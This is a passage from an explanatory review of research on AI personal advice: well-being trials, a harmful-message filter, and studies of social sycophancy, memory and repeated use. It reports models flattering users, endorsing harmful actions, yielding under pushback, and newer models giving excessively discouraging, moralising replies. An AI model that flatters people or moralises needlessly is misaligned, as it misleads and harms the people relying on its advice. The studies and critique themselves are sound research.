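Answers to such questions tend to be correlated, since a depressed person often also sleeps badly and enjoys work less. Exploratory factor analysis is a statistical method that uses these correlations to find what the answers have in common and to give each question a weight. Luettgau and colleagues used it to extract a single factor, which they treated as general well-being. They calculated the weights from the first round of answers and kept them for the later rounds so that scores from different dates were comparable.

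This one factor explained only 27.3% of the variation in the answers. A person whose back pain eased might change a few answers about physical symptoms but not those about work or social life, so the combined score would barely change. The outcome measures also included no direct question about whether the original problem had been solved. The results therefore reflect general well-being and could leave out a benefit limited to one problem.

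### What happened to well-being

Each number in the table is the difference between two groups in how much their combined score changed from before the conversation. A negative number means that the first group did worse than the second.

| Comparison | Just after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice groups with control group | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
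| Personalised advice with control group | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | About 0 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| People who followed advice with those who did not, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| People who followed advice with those who did not, control group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

These differences are small. Factor scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a drop of 0.09 would move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 46th percentile. By the follow-up, the gap between the advice groups and the control group had closed. The interval is narrow enough that personal advice is unlikely to have an advantage of more than 0.04, which makes this null result more informative than one from a small study would be.

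At follow-up, well-being was 0.05 higher with personalised advice than with non-personalised advice (interval 0.01 to 0.08). But the personalised groups were level with the control group, which chatted about hobbies, so personalising the advice seems only to have offset a small disadvantage of discussing a problem.

Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but in their discussion that the conversations temporarily boosted it. The first statement compares the advice groups with the control group, and the second compares how people felt before and after the conversation. For example, if the average score rose by 0.20 after the control group's hobby chat and by 0.11 after advice (invented numbers), people who received advice would feel better than before, but their gain would be 0.09 smaller than the control group's.

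If both groups improved, Luettgau and colleagues' claim in their results that talking about a personal problem "initially even made people feel worse" is misleading, because those people only improved less. The trial also can't show that the AI caused the improvement, because no group filled in the questionnaires twice without talking to it. People may simply feel better at the end of a paid session than at the start.

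### Following advice and benefiting from it

When people follow a chatbot's advice, it shows that they found the advice persuasive and practical enough to try, but not that the advice was right. For example, a person can take the evening walk that a chatbot recommends every day for two weeks and still sleep badly.

Participants who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who did not. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they also gave ratings about one point higher out of five. But both differences were just as large in the control group, which received advice about hobbies.

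The timing also makes it doubtful that following the advice caused the gain. People who later followed the advice had already improved more by the end of the 20-minute conversation, before they could act on it. Some of the difference must therefore come from the people themselves or from how the conversation went. For example, more motivated or optimistic people may have been more likely both to try the advice and to feel better. In the advice groups, the difference grew from 0.05 to 0.11 by the follow-up, so acting on the advice may still have helped somewhat.

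The comparison with the control group cannot settle this either. Suppose that following advice raises well-being by 0.11, whatever the advice is about. Adherence was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups, so their average would be only about 0.02 higher than the control group's, which is well within the interval at follow-up. The trial is good evidence that discussing a problem with GPT-4o did no more for general well-being than discussing a hobby with it, but much weaker evidence that acting on the advice has no effect.

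*Bloom* (2025) found a similar result when it tested an exercise app with and without an LLM coach. Self-reported physical activity rose by about 80% in the LLM group, but it rose by about the same amount in the group without the LLM. A study without this control group could have wrongly credited the whole increase to the coach. Results varied widely between individuals, so the coach could still have moderately increased or reduced activity.

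*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) distinguishes more directly between following AI advice and benefiting from it. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and could change it after seeing an AI recommendation that was either conservative or aggressive, meaning riskier. Of these employees, 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those who did moved in the recommended direction. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not improve their expected returns for that risk. Two leading AI models also gave substantially different recommendations from identical information, and people partly followed whichever recommendation they received.

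### How safe the advice was

A second AI model checked every message for harmful advice before the participant saw it. Doctors, therapists, career coaches and relationship counsellors had helped to write standards for harmful advice and had rated thousands of examples. The researchers used these standards and ratings to train the checking model, a small version of Meta's Llama. When it flagged a message, GPT-4o had to write a new one.

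After the trial, the researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

The real rate may be higher, because the review covered only messages that the filter had flagged and so left out any harmful ones it missed. The filter was 96% accurate in tests, but the tests excluded borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify. The professionals also often disagreed about how harmful an example was. Their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Checking messages one at a time is also a poor way to catch the failure that Hua and colleagues found, where a model does not ask the question that would have revealed a danger.

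The longer safety prompt did not reduce the number of harmful messages. Luettgau and colleagues infer that prompting has limited impact on safety, but there were so few harmful messages in total that the trial could easily have missed an improvement.

The researchers also looked for people whose mental health got worse even though the averages did not. In every group, including the control group, about 6% to 8% of people moved into the clinical range on a two-question screen for depression or anxiety, or had a marked increase in symptoms. In the control group that was 15 to 20 people, too few to rule out a modest difference in risk. And because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, it can't show whether as many people would have got worse over those few weeks anyway.

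### A larger version of the trial

In August 2026 the team published a version with 6,474 UK adults and two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to Yamashita (2026) in the Japanese outlet ITmedia News, between 74.6% and 79.3% of people in the advice groups reported following the advice, compared with 55.4% in the control group, a somewhat larger difference than in the first version. More than 65% followed high-stakes advice. Well-being in the advice groups was again lower than in the control group just after the conversation and no different at follow-up.

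The Japanese personal website Pahoo (2026) adds that well-being rose in both groups right after the conversation, which supports the original discussion's wording over the abstract's. It also reports that adherence fell slightly as problems became more important, so users may take the stakes into account a little after all. The share of potentially harmful messages was higher than before, at 0.33%, and without the filter 73 people would have seen at least one.

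The results from the new models make it unlikely that the findings were specific to GPT-4o. But the same team ran both versions with the same basic design, so the larger sample makes the estimates more precise without fixing the weaknesses of the comparison.

### Compared with a friend, or with nobody

The most important of these weaknesses is that the control group also talked to an AI. The trial therefore did not test whether people would have been just as well off without the chatbot, although the study's title, which ends "but it does not improve their well-being", could give that impression. A pleasant 20-minute conversation about gardening might be good for people, in which case advice could be equally good and still show no advantage. It is also possible that neither helps. To learn whether AI advice is better than the alternatives, researchers would have to compare it with a friend's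 advice, a web search or no help at all.

In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to divide the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before the final decision, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how they chose to divide the prize.

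This result seems to conflict with the finding that three in four people followed AI advice, but the decisions were very different. People who want to sleep better are looking for something to try, whereas people dividing up a prize may already know what they want. The effects could also have cancelled out if some advisers encouraged people to share the prize and others encouraged them to keep it. The experiment suggests that AI advice may not influence every kind of decision, but it did not test effects on well-being.

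Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to a comparison with no AI by having 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socialising and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they returned to AI. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

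These users relied on AI mostly for productivity, so the result is not direct evidence about personal advice. But it does suggest a possible drawback. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a difficult sister may get good advice but miss a phone call with a friend that would have helped in other ways. Luettgau and colleagues could not detect this in their trial because the people who discussed hobbies would have missed the same call.

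### Reported behaviour

Participants in the UK trial reported their own adherence, and nobody verified their reports. Some may have overstated it to please the researchers, or remembered doing things they had only intended to do. If this happened equally in all groups, it would inflate both reported rates (75.6% and 59.5%) without much effect on the gap between them. But people who had spent 20 minutes on a personal problem may have felt more pressure to report progress, which would also widen the gap.

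The pension experiment is partly reassuring because the researchers could see participants' portfolios before and after the advice. But participants changed their portfolios during the study, which takes much less effort than giving up cigarettes or talking to a manager in the two weeks afterwards.

Whether people accept AI advice seems to depend partly on its quality. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants trusted human advisers more but changed their minds just as much after advice from an LLM about everyday moral dilemmas. According to *Tailored to you*, which summarises the same research, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Changing one's judgement of a dilemma is easier than changing one's own life, but the finding suggests that adherence in the UK trial was high partly because people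 found GPT-4o's reasons convincing.

### One conversation with people who were mostly well

A single session is a reasonable model of advice seeking, but it gives advice few chances to work. A user who tries an earlier bedtime without success could normally go back and ask for something else. Trials of repeated use have had more mixed results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students used Flourish, a well-being app, for six weeks, on about three and a half days a week on average. Their loneliness fell faster than the control group's, and their sense of belonging improved. Flourish differs from a single chat with GPT-4o in both its design and how long people used it, so the trial does not show which made the difference.

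People in the UK trial also talked to the AI because the researchers had asked them to, so although they could choose the subject, they may not have wanted advice that day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days, provides some evidence that this choice matters. If people benefit more when they decide for themselves to ask, the UK trial may underestimate how much AI advice helps the people who normally use it.

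Finally, the sample came from the general population, and most people brought fairly low-stakes problems. People who already feel well have less room to improve, so the average could hide a benefit, or harm, to those who are struggling. The cases that have caused the most public concern involved severe distress and long, intense use, conditions that Luettgau and colleagues avoided on ethical grounds. The low rate of harmful messages therefore applies to short, filtered conversations with typical adults and doesn't show that talking to a chatbot every night is safe for someone in crisis.

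## Agreement and flattery in answers about people's own lives

The filter in the UK trial looked for harmful messages, but a message can pass such a filter and still mislead, for example by telling someone who behaved badly in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether models would agree with false factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what a user says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts their statement but tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

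### Why personal questions invite agreement

When someone asks about a quarrel, the model has only one side of it. The user decides what to include, usually without meaning to mislead, and the model cannot ask the other person what happened. The user also cares what the answer is. A man who has stopped speaking to his mother would like to hear that this was reasonable, and he cannot look up the correct answer as he could for a factual question.

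Training adds to the problem. Companies use people's ratings of chatbot replies to make the model produce more of the replies people like. If people like to be told they are right, this rewards agreement even when they are wrong. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company gave a similar explanation, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to The Verge Today. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science* about Cheng and colleagues' study, Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on what users prefer.

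### When reassurance is warranted

Agreement is sycophantic only if it goes beyond the evidence, and that can be hard to judge in personal matters. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages without asking and has twice denied saying things she clearly remembers, and she asks whether he is manipulating her.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives almost this case as an example of sycophancy. A model that has heard only the user's account agrees that her partner is "definitely gaslighting" her, meaning that he is making her doubt her own memory. But avoiding any judgement could also do harm. If the boyfriend is controlling her, advice to see things from his side might keep her in a dangerous relationship.

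A better reply would treat the two complaints differently. Reading someone's messages without permission is a breach of trust whatever the reason, so the reply can say so and tell her that it makes sense to be upset. The denials are harder to interpret because they could come from manipulation, a bad memory on either side or an ordinary misunderstanding. The reply could ask whether he also keeps her away from friends or whether she is afraid of him, since either would make the situation more serious. It can take her distress seriously without diagnosing him from her description alone.

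This also makes sycophancy hard to measure. A person or AI model grading the reply has only the same one-sided account of what the boyfriend did. Researchers therefore need another standard, such as what other people would have told her.

### Models compared with human judges

Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgements as their standard. They gave 11 models three sets of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, which Reddit users or professional advice columnists had already answered
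- 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong; in all of these, the forum had decided against the poster
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

Between March and August 2025, the researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, three Llama models from Meta, two models from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen. Newer models have since replaced them. The list of models comes from the first version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title.

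For the forum posts, each model could reply only with the forum's abbreviation for "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong". For the other two sets, the models answered freely, and GPT-4o sorted the answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be in percentage points. For general advice, the human rate was 39%, and the researchers label the models' results as differences from that baseline. The average difference is 48, which would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 49% would put them at about 58%. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% covers both general advice and the forum posts. A relative increase can't be calculated for the forum posts because the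 human rate was zero.

The 87% also excludes most of the answers. A typical model explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. If someone asked how to word a message to an ex-partner and the model simply drafted one, the answer would not count. When the researchers included the other answers in the analysis, the models still endorsed users far more often than people did.

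On the forum posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Random verdicts would have produced about the same figure, so this result alone shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that they favoured the user. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions on which they took a clear position, which is harder to explain as a difference of opinion with Reddit.

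The wording of the replies helps to explain why users might miss this. In one post, a man asked if he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. According to Stanford University, a model answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The Decoder quotes the case of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

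Reddit users are a debatable standard, because a close friend might have been kinder or blunter than a stranger. Cheng and colleagues concede in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to Meng's letter, that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a neutral outside opinion from AI. The results also held when they used paid online raters as the comparison.

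### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether agreement affects users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

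Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated how likely they were to use the same adviser again. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after agreement than after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair | Likelihood of returning |
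|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. In the live chat, agreement made participants about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable model's answers as about 9% better and trusted it more. Companies use ratings like these in training, so the experiment supports the explanation that training on ratings encourages sycophancy.

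The tone of the reply made no difference to how people judged the conflict. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by AI, but it influenced them just as much, so telling users that a chatbot's answers come from AI would probably not protect them. According to Stanford University, participants also rated the agreeable and disapproving models as equally objective.

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the analysis was exploratory and nobody received the messages. The researchers also did not follow up with the live-chat participants to see whether they made up with anyone.

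The most important limitation is that all three experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they cannot show whether agreement made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chat, nobody judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them an apology would not necessarily have been the better outcome.

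In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot for comparison. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. Those who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or find it harder to take that person's perspective, than those who used the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But the null result suggests that part of the effect in the *Science* study came from the disapproving replies.

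The word "dependence" in the title of the *Science* study refers only to trust and the intention to return after one session, which is much less than emotional dependence.

### How often it happens in real conversations

Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations that users had started for their own reasons. It sampled one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

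A Claude model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The rate was higher for spirituality, but relationships produced more sycophantic conversations because people asked about them more often. About a quarter of the roughly 4,500 relationship conversations were sycophantic, compared with about 7% of conversations on all other subjects combined. Across all 37,657 conversations, about 3,390 (9%) were sycophantic, and about 1,130 of those, or a third, were about relationships. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped some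 users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pressure from users. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not.

These figures explain only a small part of the difference. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the risk, then pushback that is 6 points more common would raise the overall rate by about half a point, but the rate for relationships was about 18 points higher than for the other subjects. Pushback may have a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or the one-sided account may matter more. The measure is also biased towards finding a link with pushback, because a model can only give up its position when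 someone challenges it.

The 9% figure and the *Science* study's 87% for general advice measure different things. Cheng and colleagues counted every explicit endorsement, including deserved ones, and left out answers that took no clear side. Anthropic counted only agreement that its grader rated excessive, as a share of all guidance conversations. The models were also about a year apart, so the gap between the figures does not measure how much sycophancy has fallen.

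### Training a model to disagree

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers identified what users did before Claude gave in, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They used these patterns to create invented conversations about relationships.
3. Claude wrote two replies to each one, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.
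4. To test the new models, the researchers took real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. The users had shared these with Anthropic through its feedback button.
5. Each new model received part of such a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, and then had to continue. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

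Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. It also improved in other subjects, even though the invented conversations were all about relationships.

Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This mix of reassurance and disagreement is probably more useful to the person than replies from a model that has simply learned to object.

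The company does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. Testing this would have required training a second Opus 4.7 in the same way but without the invented conversations. The choice of test conversations could also have exaggerated the difference. If many of them came from Opus 4.6, the test included many cases that model had already got wrong.

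Anthropic was also grading its own product. It decided what counted as sycophancy, used Claude models as graders and published the results itself. Staff checked grades by hand only for a small number of conversations that users had agreed to share. If the grading model tended to agree too readily with sympathetic users, it could have missed the same fault in the model it graded. Outside researchers would need access to the conversations to check this, and access is difficult to get because the conversations are private.

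Later results suggest that models can become too discouraging as they become less sycophantic. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A user who wants to leave a secure job may need to hear about the risks, but a model that discourages every such plan is no better at judging them than one that praises them all.

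It is hard to tell from such assessments how often users of the newest models will encounter either fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of general behaviour in which one AI model tests another in about 4,100 sessions, mostly in simulated situations, and a third scores the results. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on which situations it chose to include.

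Some remedies don't require retraining the model. The Stanford researchers found that a model became more critical when they had it begin its answer with "wait a minute". In a two-day pilot for *Tailored to you*, researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in conversations about relationships, and they corrected this by changing its instructions. Such changes are easy to make, but each app's developer has to make them, and the *Science* study suggests that users may rate the less agreeable version lower.

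### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Most of these experiments ended after one conversation, but many people go back to a chatbot with their next problem. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so agreement could do more damage than in an ordinary chat.

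People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people became less satisfied because they were comparing their friends and family with a chatbot that made them feel understood without having to make any effort themselves.

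This explanation fits two of their shorter experiments. In one, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from AI. In the other, 592 people talked about a problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected that being understood would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. If they then decide not to talk to that person, they may miss out on disagreement as well as sympathy.

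The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure instead of a main outcome. Both groups in the comparison used AI, and the control group filled in only the first and last surveys, so the result does not show whether sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ in intellectual humility, a willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The three versions of the chatbot also had similar effects on emotional well-being.

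Participants nevertheless rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood, even though it stored no memory between sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective, so some users seem to notice the difference when they can compare styles. But if an app let people choose a style, most might still pick the agreeable one. Participants had only three exchanges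 with each version, and they might choose differently after following its advice for a few months.

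## AI as a mentor: repeated conversations, memory and dependence

Someone who asks a chatbot once how to sleep better is seeking advice. If they return two nights later to say that the earlier bedtime didn't work, and again the next week to ask about coffee, they are using it more like a mentor. Five participants in the study by Capel and colleagues used AI this way. One used ChatGPT as a triathlon coach, one had an AI review her sleep data, one treated ChatGPT as a counsellor, and two talked to an AI as they would to a friend or confidant.

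Mentorship involves more than a single exchange. The user gives the AI a role, such as coach. The conversation continues in one thread, so later questions can build on earlier ones, or the system stores information about the user and uses it in new conversations. Most importantly, the user tries the advice and reports back, so the AI can revise it.

### From a training plan to a medical check

R1, one of the researchers who took part in their own study, asked ChatGPT to act as her coach and write an 18-week programme for an Olympic-distance triathlon. It gave her a detailed plan for each week. When she tried to put the sessions into her calendar, she noticed that she kept prioritising other things. She went back to the same thread, explained this and asked how to fit the training in. ChatGPT's suggestions included training before work.

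R1 tried it, but she could not get up early enough and had little motivation to exercise, which was unusual for her. She has an autoimmune condition that can cause fatigue, so she had it checked.

ChatGPT offered R1 ordinary time-management tips and did not recognise her fatigue. When the tips failed, she drew her own conclusion, because she knew how she normally felt about exercise. A printed training plan might have led her to the same discovery, but the continuing conversation gave her a reason to describe the problem and a second thing to try. When that second attempt failed, a scheduling problem looked less likely.

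In another thread, R1 asked how to manage her condition to feel less tired. ChatGPT said an anti-inflammatory diet could help, which included avoiding vegetable and seed oils. She had seen such claims online and doubted them. She had also written a review that covered contestable AI, systems whose output users can challenge, so she asked for research linking these oils to inflammation. ChatGPT named one study, which she found did exist.

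That answered only one of her doubts. A real study shows that the model did not invent its source, but a single paper can be weak or contradict most other research. Capel and colleagues describe the toxicity of seed oils as common misinformation. R1 had also asked for research that supported the claim. She would have learned more by asking what reviews of the evidence conclude and which studies disagree. Few users have her training, and someone unfamiliar with the seed oil debate would have had no particular reason to question the advice.

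### How a chatbot comes to know its user

A human coach gets to know a client, but the model behind a chatbot usually doesn't change between conversations. It generates each reply from the text it receives. Within a thread, this text includes the earlier messages, which is why R1 could say she was struggling and get an answer about her own plan. In a new thread, the model has no information about the user unless they provide it again or the app adds stored information to the prompt.

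An app can collect this information with a survey or from earlier conversations. Google DeepMind built both versions for the trial in *Tailored to you*. For the survey version, people spent a median of 26 minutes answering questions about their personality, life events, habits and hobbies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned the answers into a short description in plain language. For example, a high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The chatbot received the same description every day.

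In the memory version, an AI model summarised all of a person's conversations so far at the end of each day, and the chatbot received that summary the next day. It had no summary in the first session.

A survey gives the model a broad picture from the start, but it covers only what the designer thought to ask and goes out of date. Memory contains what the user chose to talk about and can record that a suggestion failed, which a mentor needs to know. But each memory summary leaves something out, and a mistake in one can carry over into later conversations. If R1 did not mention her autoimmune condition when she asked for a triathlon plan, a survey covering long-term illness could have supplied that information before the model wrote the plan. Memory would not have included the condition until she mentioned it, but after that it could have carried the condition and the failed early mornings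 into new threads.

### Five days of advice about relationships

The DeepMind trial, published in September 2026, randomly assigned people to the survey version, the memory version or a control version that kept no information about them. Participants talked to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set the topics, which included what makes a healthy relationship, how people show appreciation and where to draw boundaries. Of the 1,107 people who started, 999 completed all five sessions, and the analysis covers 992. Dropout was similar in each group.

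Most of the changes over the five days happened in all three groups, so they seem to come more from repeated use than from personalisation.

| Outcome | Change per session in all groups | Memory version compared with control | Survey version compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the AI | Up 0.15 points | No difference | No difference |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation, as rated by the user | Up 0.11 points | No difference | No difference |
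| Personal disclosures counted in the chat logs | Up 0.16 | Rose faster, by a further 0.10 per session | No significant difference on average |
| Willingness to take the AI's advice | Up 0.08 points | 0.34 points lower on the first day | 0.39 points lower on the first day, then partly caught up |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured only once | No difference | No difference |

People also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session. Those with the personalised versions clearly noticed that the chatbot knew more about them, so the lack of differences in closeness can't be explained by personalisation that was too subtle to notice. Because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, the trial can't separate the effect of repeated conversations from that of answering the same questions every day or moving on to a new topic.

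To test over-reliance after the last session, the researchers had the AI suggest unusual uses for a household item. Some of these were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but accepting a workable idea is not over-reliance. Because participants did the task only once, the test can't show whether five days of conversation had made them more reliant. It is also much easier to recognise an impossible use for a household item than wrong advice about a marriage.

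The results on disclosure suggest that people may not notice how much they share. The memory group's chat logs contained a growing number of personal details, but these participants did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. The difference in disclosure is uncertain, because the average counts of 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group narrowly missed statistical significance. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean that the details were more sensitive.

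The researchers suggest that people were initially less willing to take personalised advice because a chatbot that already seemed to know them felt intrusive. That could explain the result for the survey version, but not for the memory version, which had no information about anyone on the first day. A better explanation, given in a footnote, is that both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers, which may have changed the advice itself. In the UK trial of GPT-4o, personal information slightly raised the share of people who later reported following advice, so the effect of personalisation may also depend on what researchers measure and when.

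Participants rated how comfortable they were asking each kind of adviser for advice, before and after the study. The researchers compared the final ratings for people with the final rating for the chatbot, adjusting for the starting ratings. Friends scored 0.62 points below the chatbot, experts 0.66 below and acquaintances 1.26 below. In their discussion, the researchers write that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The results do not quite show this, because they compare people with the chatbot rather than comfort before and after the study.

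In an invented example, someone rates both a friend and the chatbot at 5 before the study, then rates the friend at 5 and the chatbot at 5.6 afterwards. The friend's rating has fallen by 0.6 points relative to the chatbot's, even though the person is just as comfortable with the friend as before. The published analysis can't distinguish this from a real decline in comfort with the friend.

The gap between experts and the chatbot was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group than in the control group. The gap between friends and the chatbot was 0.25 points smaller, which was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a file on the user feels like a machine, while a chatbot that remembers the previous day's conversation feels more like a person and can more easily replace one. But users of the control version, which remembered nothing from the day before,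 showed the same pattern as the memory group.

By the end, participants also rated it 0.74 points more acceptable for people in general to share intimate information with chatbots, and 0.47 points more acceptable to seek friendship from them. They did not become more accepting of friendship with a chatbot when it had personal information about them. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which *Tailored to you* cites, found that giving an AI access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but made no difference to their social and emotional health.

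### An app designed for repeated use

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested whether repeated use of an app called Flourish made people feel better, which the DeepMind trial did not test. In autumn 2024, 486 undergraduates at two US universities and a community college took part in the randomised trial. One group got the app for six weeks, and the others stayed on a waiting list with their college's usual support.

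The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests something to do, such as writing down three good things, taking a walk in nature or paying someone a compliment. It also sums up their moods in a weekly report. Students had to use it at least twice a week, but the total time was only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

Students with the app did better over time than those on the waiting list in positive mood, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships. App users improved on some of these measures, while on others the app seemed to prevent a decline. Mindfulness, for example, fell in the waiting-list group over the term but stayed level among app users. The app had no significant effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

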